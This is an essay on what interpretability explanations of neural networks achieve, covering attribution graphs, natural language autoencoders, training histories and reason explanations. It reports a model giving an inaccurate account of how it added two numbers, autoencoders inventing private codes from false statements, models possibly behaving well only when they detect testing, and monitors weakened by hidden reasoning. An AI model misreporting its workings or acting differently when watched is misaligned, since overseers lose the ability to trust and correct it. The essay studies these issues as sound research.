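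Both objections apply to networks, and networks have a real counterpart to the five-minute-old person. Anyone can copy the weights of the network that adds modulo 113 into a new file. The copy has never been trained, but it works in exactly the same way, and the same circles explain its answers. Researchers have also set weights by hand, for example to test their account of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Ludwig's point about order also shows what a historical explanation of a network should mention. If part of a network now responds to curves, the explanation should mention which patterns that part picked out in the training data, and these may have been something else that usually came with curves.

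### The case for studying training

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) think AI researchers should put more effort into asking why models develop their behaviour. When a model misbehaves, developers usually patch the finished model. Biderman and colleagues compare this to film crews planning to fix their mistakes in post-production. They agree that it is useful to know why a model gave a certain output for a certain input, but consider this "fundamentally limited" as science.

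Their main reason is generality. A typical study of a circuit examines one network at one moment, which leaves open whether the same circuit exists in a larger model or in one with a different random start. A theory of training would apply to every network that the training could produce. They cite a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The overall mechanisms were fairly stable, but the individual units involved kept changing. A claim that a certain unit in the eighth layer detects a certain kind of word may therefore hold only for one network at one point in its training.

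Knowing how training produced a mechanism can also correct a mistaken account of it. Some units in image classifiers respond to only one category, such as a single breed of dog, and studying them once seemed a promising way to understand these networks. Researchers later found that these units made performance worse, and in 2023 Ranadive and colleagues explained this by showing that the units are left over from early training.

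This is a good example, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Biderman and colleagues want. Experiments on trained networks had already shown that the units did harm. The units' history explained why they were there, which is a different question. A science of AI surely needs to answer both questions, but an answer to one can be complete without an answer to the other.

Studying training is more plausibly indispensable when it includes experiments. Language models develop internal structures for syntax quite suddenly, and soon afterwards their grammar improves. Chen and colleagues changed when these structures developed and confirmed that they helped to cause the improvement, which nobody could have established by examining the finished model.

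A historical question, such as which training examples made a model behave in a certain way, can be as ambiguous as any other. Biderman and colleagues point out that this one could mean which examples would matter if developers shuffled the data and trained a new model, or which examples mattered in the actual training run, where later ones had more influence. Researchers often confuse the two.

### Physics for interpretability's biology

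*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is more conciliatory, holding that mechanistic interpretability should be the biology of neural networks and a theory of training their physics. Researchers know everything that goes into training: the network's design, the data, the goal and the rule for changing the weights. The difficulty is that these interact in complicated ways. The proposed theory would start from these known ingredients and predict measurable quantities, mostly broad averages rather than how each weight changes.

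Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide an example of how this could help. Many interpretability methods assume that a concept has the same direction in a network's activations whatever the context, so that the step from "queen" to "king" is parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Yang and colleagues asked when training makes such steps parallel. They studied simple networks that learn about red and blue squares and circles, and measured how nearly the step from circle to square is the same for red shapes as for blue ones. A score of 1 means exactly parallel. At the end of training, the score is

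(1 − √(xy)) / (1 + √(xy)).

Here x describes the inputs and y describes the answers the network has to learn. Each is the strength of a mixed distinction, which groups red squares with blue circles, divided by the strength of the plain distinction between squares and circles. If x is 0.25 and y is 0.04, the square root of xy is 0.1 and the score is about 0.82. If the answers are simple labels for shape and colour, y is 0 and the steps become perfectly parallel, however messy the inputs are.

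The formula relies on the strong simplifying assumptions that the network has no non-linear steps and that its output weights are always the best possible. But it explains something that interpretability researchers usually take for granted. It is also useful in practice, because a low score means that a probe that has learned to recognise squares among red shapes will make more mistakes on blue ones. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to networks with non-linear steps and predicted that these steps make concepts less parallel. They found signs of this in Gemma 4, a family of open language models from Google.

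A theory like this won't explain why one particular network uses frequency 14, just as physics doesn't explain why a particular zebra has a certain stripe. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, helps to distinguish such explanations. It classifies them by the level of organisation they describe, their method of analysis, the period of time they cover and how widely they apply. Grokking is one of its two test cases. The period an explanation covers is different from how widely it applies, though the two are easy to confuse because Biderman and colleagues recommend studying training partly for the sake of generality. The three phases that Nanda and colleagues described cover a long period in just a few networks, while the argument from symmetry covers no period and applies to every network with the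 task.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) questions the search for mechanisms when abilities appear suddenly. It cites evidence of grokking in the training of a large language model, where performance on different subjects improved at different times. If the same pattern keeps recurring, the paper suggests, it may be a law of how networks learn, and a mechanistic explanation of it is "not a satisfactory goal". The network that adds modulo 113 is a counterexample. Researchers couldn't explain its sudden improvement until they knew the mechanism, and then they could watch the mechanism form. Knowing only that networks often improve late would have led them to expect more sudden improvements, but would not have explained them.

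### Explaining how without explaining where from

William Harvey published his explanation of how the heart pumps blood around the body in 1628, 231 years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He didn't know how animals came to have hearts, but he still explained the circulation of the blood. Mechanists can make the same argument about networks. The circles explain how the network gets from 4 and 11 to 15, and adding the history of the weights wouldn't improve that explanation.

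Biderman and colleagues could reply that Harvey's account applied to every human heart, while an account of one network may apply only to that network. That is a fair criticism of much of the research, but studying training isn't the only way to address it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of circuits in trained networks to look for a shared mechanism.

Training history can also be evidence for an explanation without being part of it. When several translations fit a finished network equally well, the record of its training may support one over the others, for instance if the structures that translation describes formed just as the ability appeared.

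A mechanist can't treat every question about a network as a question about how it works. Someone who asks why a network adds on circles instead of looking up the answer in a table may already know the mechanism and want to know why training favoured it over the table. Copying the weights doesn't make the training history irrelevant to such a question. The copy uses frequency 14 because the original did, and the original used it because of chance differences among random numbers at the start of its training.

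## What do translations of large language models explain so far?

A network that only adds modulo 113 is far easier to study than a language model that can add, write poems and answer questions about geography. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how a language model gets from a particular prompt to its next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

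### A readable copy

In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary units process the information at each position. Many of these units are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from its input rather than re-expressing a layer's activations. Its units are the features, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block.

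Training rewards the transcoder for matching the blocks' output and penalises it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active at each word or word fragment. Researchers label a feature by looking at passages that activate it and at the words it makes more likely.

Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", a fairly rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts where that model had predicted the next word correctly but not very confidently. The copy's first choice of word matched the original's in half the cases.

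To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy so that it reproduces the original model's activations and output on that prompt exactly. They run the original, record the difference between each block's output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the copy's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, to match the original's. The exact match isn't evidence that the two work alike, because a transcoder with no useful features would match just as exactly if the error nodes supplied each block's entire output.

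Holding attention constant makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. If the source feature s has activation a_s and its connection to the target feature t has strength w_st, its influence is

A_st = a_s × w_st.

The influences on the target add up to its total input, and the target becomes active if this total passes its threshold. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the possible next words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

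### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continues with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph showed both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a two-step route. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

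The graph describes the copy, so it only provides a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers got the variable to test from the graph instead of having to think of it in advance.

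The method also found evidence that Claude sometimes plans rhymes in advance. When Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of that line. When they inserted features for a planned word into 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the plans.

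Some of these interventions were unnaturally strong. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, the researchers activated the synonym features at six times the level they had reached in a prompt that asked for a synonym. This shows that the features can change Claude's answer, but it is weaker evidence of their effect at ordinary levels.

### Adding 36 and 59

Beckmann and Queloz's description of separate mechanisms in Claude's addition comes from these papers. When Claude adds 36 and 59, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature, because it works like a remembered line of the addition table. Other features, for the rough size of each number, feed a feature for something near 36 plus something near 60, which promotes answers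 near 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude doesn't need to carry a one, because the estimate is already of the whole sum.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such readings of the digits "with a grain of salt". The interventions are better evidence for the division into two pathways than for the details of either pathway.

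Better evidence comes from cases where Claude wasn't explicitly asked to add. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude changed the year to 1998. There would be no reason to expect the translation to hold for a citation if it had merely been fitted to sums like 36 + 59.

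Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Claude had described a correct method taught at school, but not the one they found. Their explanation is that Claude learned to describe its methods by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

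The pathways aren't necessarily the only correct account, either. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found evidence for something like the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are largely high- and low-precision versions of that method, though some, such as a feature for answers that begin with 95, don't fit it. They don't claim to have found the simplest way to divide up the computation.

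The labels are also partly the researchers' work. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that features, circuits and graphs are surrogates for the model, and that people can mistake the abstractions they impose on a surrogate for the model's own concepts. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake with addition. From example passages alone, they at first thought that the feature for 6 plus 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could plot every feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can make a complete plot like that for the features involved in, say, refusing a harmful request.

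### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they add that even the successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 50 per cent figure for the smaller model is a separate measure of how often the uncorrected copy picks the same next word, and it doesn't show whether anyone understood why.

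In a more objective check, researchers removed one feature from the original model and compared the effect on a second feature with the influence calculated from the graph. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the calculated and measured effects were always ranked in the same order. The copy's responses to interventions were reasonably close to the original's one layer after the intervention, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

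Many of the failures come from holding attention constant. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier but not how attention located it, which the older work on induction heads explains. Similarly, when Claude picks (B) 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the letter B back to the correct option without showing how Claude determined that it was correct. Error nodes cause other failures. Claude refused a request, written in garbled capitals, for password-stealing software, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

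Each graph also explains only one word or word fragment. A long answer would need hundreds of graphs and an explanation of how they fit together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems, and false confidence based on partial understanding among its risks. That risk seems real here, because a tidy diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin doesn't show how much the researchers removed to draw it.

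### Turning activations into sentences

A newer group of tools produces a description in English instead of a diagram. Some of these, including the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that supervised training of this kind needs examples for which someone already knows what the activations encode. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to discover something nobody knows.

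*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model to describe activations without anyone supplying the right descriptions. An activation here means all the numbers in one layer at one position. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short phrases about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those phrases and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

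In principle, the two copies could learn to use gibberish. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes two precautions against this. Before the joint training, the verbalizer learns from Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation. During the joint training, a penalty limits how far it drifts from the style of those summaries. These precautions keep the descriptions readable but don't make them true.

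For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Always guessing the average activation would capture none of it. Each autoencoder takes activations from a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in another language to users who had written in English, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as Russian speakers. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. The descriptions pointed to a cause that the researchers could confirm in the training data, but they didn't reveal a mechanism as the addition graph did.

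### A report or a guess?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can write a plausible story about what a model would be thinking in a given situation. If a model refuses to help with a burglary and the description reads "considering the harm to victims", anyone could have guessed that from the conversation.

Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains information about the activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this falls well short of explaining it. They imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The reconstruction score might therefore barely change if the rest of the description were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

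Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something similar by deleting claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But deleting false claims related to the topic also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, and the proportion of invented claims didn't fall during training. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, rather than what the model was doing with it.

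False statements can even help the reconstructor if they are false in a consistent way, because they can then convey information about something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes experiments in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. The verbalizer and reconstructor regularly developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Two obvious changes to the training failed to prevent this.

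A better way to detect guessing is to change only the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a tool that ranks candidate concepts. The researchers keep the candidates fixed and swap in an activation from elsewhere. If the ranking depends on the activation, it should change. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, went further and built new activations by adding and subtracting others, as in the classic analogy "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy ("queen" in this example) and rarely the subtracted word. No text had produced these activations, so the verbalizer can't have been summarising a passage.

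Researchers can also look in translations for facts that the model doesn't state when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. It asks Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of its own activations on the essay. If the model does better with the descriptions, they must contain something that it didn't report from the text.

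These tests can show that a description depends on the activation, but the model might still make no use of what the description mentions. Checking whether it does requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude intended to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal link, but point out that they don't establish whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else.

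The distinction matters most for descriptions of Claude as believing it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these became more or less common, as expected, when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations. But a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way, so this evidence isn't enough to show what Claude believes. Either kind of state would give an auditor reason to worry that good behaviour in tests won't carry over to real use.

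The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool, estimates which concepts a layer represents from how small changes in its activations affect later parts of the network, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy groups of activations and more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is still a single linear map at each layer, which prevents it from fabricating a story but also from producing full sentences.

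Lindsey reported in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that do this, although its interpretability team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Anthropic uses them partly because the alternative, reading the reasoning a model writes out, is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

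### The search box that wasn't there

Researchers can also detect and correct a behaviour without being able to explain it. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a model that carries out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". Of its 2,071 actions over 300 browsing sessions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list it was given.

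The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe would rank the invented one as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. They then took a probe from slightly later, when the model was about to name part of the page, and used it to find a direction for steering the model's activations. Steering corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones.

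This is impressive control, but the researchers couldn't find out how the model reached its decisions. When they adjusted particular attention heads and blocks of units instead, the best combination corrected only 8.9 per cent of the inventions. Disrupting single components made the model invent things, but these were often nonsense strings rather than plausible search boxes. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, but none of the features it found explained the behaviour. The successful direction wasn't a clean representation of the mistake either, because it lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the text format of the list of actions.

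Some of the difficulty came from studying an agent. To see what makes a difference, researchers prefer to compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Dallas" and "Oakland", but two steps of a browsing session differ in the page, the task and everything the agent has done so far. When Aghzal and colleagues made a pair by removing the action that the model had correctly chosen, the model invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and the two sessions soon had little in common. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier, so when the researchers scrambled the list, it could recover the answer from its history instead.

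The study covers one kind of mistake in one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it didn't use attribution graphs. But those graphs trace one word at a time with attention held constant, so it would probably have been hard to use them to explain a decision that depends on a long list and a longer history.

### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott think researchers should have expected results like these. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

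This is a good argument against starting from the smallest parts, and Putnam would have agreed with it. But meteorologists explain storms by fronts and differences in pressure, which are higher-level causes. An account of a network at a higher level could also be a causal translation. The argument only counts against the whole search for causal translations if networks have no useful higher-level causes, and the experiments with Texas and California suggest they have some.

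Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a model whose weights fill terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model. They are probably right about the whole model, but an explanation of one behaviour has much less to compress. The account of how Claude adds, for example, fits in a paragraph because it isn't meant to describe all of Claude. It is harder to answer their related objection that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

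Their remaining argument is that a decade of methods raised hopes and then disappointed. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of Chinchilla involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Their verdict in May 2025 was that the returns were "roughly nonexistent". That was harsh even then, because the work on addition had come out two months earlier. Since then, a natural language autoencoder has helped to find faulty training data in a model about to be released. But neither result comes close to the full understanding that many researchers had hoped for.

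Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthening or weakening them. The steering that corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions was this general kind of intervention. That result shows why the approach is attractive, but also that it can depend on something as trivial as the format of a list. Working from the top down also requires knowing what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that guessing the mechanism is often the hardest step. A researcher who tested only whether Claude adds by carrying a one could have ruled that out without thinking of the two pathways it uses instead.

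Other researchers have conceded part of the criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution it could measure. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Nanda, pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. Both teams have changed their priorities, but that doesn't mean they have decided there are no mechanisms to find.

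In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped to find the curve detectors in InceptionV1, now thinks that researchers gave up on a network's own units too soon. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to them, and they took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that network's design. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the network's size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer easy to interpret. The hypothesis also covers most units in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If it is right, researchers may not need transcoders, or the error nodes that come with them.

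testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises related evidence from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, and automatically written descriptions of units predicted when they would be active. But testingthewaters also points out that one of the original reasons for studying mechanisms was to anticipate what models will do in situations unlike their training. A label that fits a unit on familiar text may not help with that. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in BERT. When they tried a different collection of sentences, the pattern disappeared.

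## Does an explanation have to give reasons, or suit its audience?

A neural network rates a prisoner as high risk, and the parole board keeps him in prison. Suppose researchers had a causal translation of the network that passed every swap test. The prisoner could read all of it and still feel that his question had not been answered, because he wants to know whether the board had good grounds for its decision. When a person makes a decision like this, we ask for their reasons and expect to hear what they believed and were trying to achieve.

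### Treating a network like a parole officer

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that everyday explanations of this kind are often enough for machines too, if the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified. If a town council banned tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that it wanted to protect the area's parks and believed a ban was necessary to do so than from scans of its members' brains taken before the vote. Zerilli thinks we should hold a machine that does a person's job to the same standard, since human brains are at least as hard to follow as these networks.

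The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. The design stance uses knowledge of how its parts work together, such as a diagram of a chainsaw provides. The intentional stance involves treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is by far the most practical for someone playing against a chess computer. The player can assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will probably play one of the best few moves. Dennett holds that if treating a system this way predicts its behaviour reliably and efficiently, we can simply say that it has those beliefs and desires.

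On this view, a parole network's beliefs include the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. One such generalisation might be that prisoners over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high risk. If that were its only rule, anyone could predict that an 18-year-old with an offence scored at 7 would count as low risk. If the network also associated Hispanic heritage with crime, someone who knew this could mount a legal challenge without knowing the network's weights.

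Zerilli's clearest real example is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which fits a simple formula to a classifier's behaviour, and found that the network was relying on snow in the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures had been standing in snow. Zerilli restates this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. That belief is a bad reason to classify an animal as a wolf, and knowing that the network relied on it is enough to reject the classification.

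However, Zerilli also requires that the explanation predict what the system will do with other inputs, because this shows that the factors cited really affected the answer. If removing the snow didn't change the answer, the explanation would be wrong, however natural it sounded. So even this defence of reasons depends partly on the kind of what-if questions that causal explanations answer.

But an explanation can predict a system's outputs without identifying their cause. Suppose a network scores prisoners using their ages and criminal records but never receives their race, which is correlated with both. An explanation that cites race may predict the scores well. Zerilli calls this explanation valuable but somewhat misleading. It wrongly implies that changing a prisoner's race and nothing else would change his score.

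Zerilli accepts that engineers need a deeper account to repair or improve a system. Zerilli also assumes that networks trained to make one kind of prediction are too simple to have ulterior motives. That may be true of a parole network, but auditors of language models can't assume it when they are checking whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

### What makes something a reason

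In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that the parole network has no reasons for an explanation to report. Graff means motivating reasons, the considerations that move someone to act, and discusses two families of views about them.

On one family of views, a reason explanation must cite causal states or dispositions of the agent that support a normative attitude, such as regarding something as a point in favour of the action. A woman who takes an umbrella because it's raining regards the rain as a good reason to take it, whereas a barometer merely responds to pressure. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground an attitude like this. Snow makes the network more likely to answer "wolf", but it doesn't follow that the network regards snow as a good reason for that answer.

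On the other family of views, a reason explanation interprets a decision by showing what seemed good about it to the person who made it. The decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker thought the decision was right. A parole officer who cites a prisoner's age can say why age matters and whether a job offer would outweigh it. If we ask why snow matters to the wolf classifier's output, the only answer is a fact about its training pictures. Graff concludes that it is better to treat the results of explainable AI as causal explanations, and that calling them reasons could lead people to rely on them too much.

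Zerilli could reply that a "belief" here is just whatever plays the role of a belief in predicting the system, and that a belief in this sense is enough to show that the wolf classifier's answer was unjustified. That seems right for a single bad classification, but it doesn't help with the further questions. Language models can at least answer such questions fluently, but it is hard to get accurate answers from them. Claude, for example, wrongly said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

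*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges Zerilli's comparison with people on different grounds. People may be as opaque as networks, but someone who gives a reason tends to regulate her behaviour to fit it. A parole officer who says she releases prisoners who have jobs to go to will feel some pressure to release the next one who has a job. Even if her statement was a poor account of her first decision, it becomes a better guide to later ones because she made it. A tool that describes a network's decision has no such effect on the network.

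Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that explanations need motivating reasons, and argue that methods like LIME can't supply them. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses Steve a loan. LIME fits a linear formula to his case, which may show that a higher income would have changed the result. If the network refuses Stacey too, her formula will be different, because a linear formula can closely match a nonlinear network near one case but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues conclude that such methods offer at most normative reasons, which would justify a decision whether or not those reasons produced it.

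They recommend asking directly whether the use of a system is justified. For an algorithm that allocates donated organs, this means asking whether the resulting pattern of allocation is fair, which explaining the algorithm wouldn't settle. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone could understand it. The prisoner's complaint about the causal translation may therefore be a request for a justification, which even a perfect explanation need not provide.

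### A frog that gives its reasons

Attributing humanlike reasons to an AI system is easy if they don't have to be its real reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a program that put into words the moves of another program playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog must dodge cars and cross on floating logs.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud and then matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers turned these pairs into a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences in similar situations. They used it to generate a sentence for each possible combination of a game state, a move and the resulting state. They then trained a network, of a type designed for translating between human languages, to turn these combinations into sentences.

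The researchers tested the network on combinations they had held back. Its sentences matched the correct rule of the grammar 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common rule would have scored 17 to 20 per cent. In a second study, 53 people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave the network's sentences, another just announced its moves, and the third displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place ratings, and one viewer said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

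The accuracy scores measure how well the sentences match a grammar based on what human players said, not whether they give the true cause of the move. The network could not determine that cause, because its input for each state was the frog's position and the layout of the map, with nothing about how the game-playing program chose its moves. In the later version described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the input also includes the number of lives left, but this too is a fact about the game.

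Suppose one program waits at the roadside because it learned in training to avoid moving in front of cars, and another waits because a fault makes it skip every third turn. If the game and the move are the same, the network receives the same input for both, and for either it might generate the sentence "The frog was waiting for a gap in the traffic." Repairing the fault would change the second program's behaviour, but nobody could have predicted that from the sentence.

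Ehsan and colleagues say that their sentences need not reflect how the program made its decision. They call the sentences rationalisations, like the plausible explanations people make up when they don't know why they did something, and suggest that a user who needs more accuracy may also need another method. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the sentences are not explanations. They describe how a move could have come about, but high-stakes decisions require an account of how they were actually made.

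Grimsley also objects that using one black box to explain another only adds to the number of things that need explaining. This objection is less convincing. A historian's brain is a black box too, but she can still correctly explain the causes of a war if her account depends on evidence about them. The newer tools that turn a model's activations into text are better in this respect, since they at least receive something from inside the model.

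### Looking for beliefs and goals inside

If a network has something like beliefs and goals, researchers might be able to find them in its activations and weights. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes making this search a central aim of interpretability research. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it's hot outside. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

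We can't identify a model's attitudes just by finding its features. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a model that represents a certain group as often being refused loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal. A circuit can show how a model gets from one state to another, but we still need to know what those states represent.

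Chalmers therefore wants a "thought log", a running record of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 0.8 confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also show which attitudes led to which others and which mechanisms were responsible.

Nobody can produce such a log yet. In one experiment, researchers changed a language model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. It advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make that connection, so it isn't clear that the researchers had given the model this belief.

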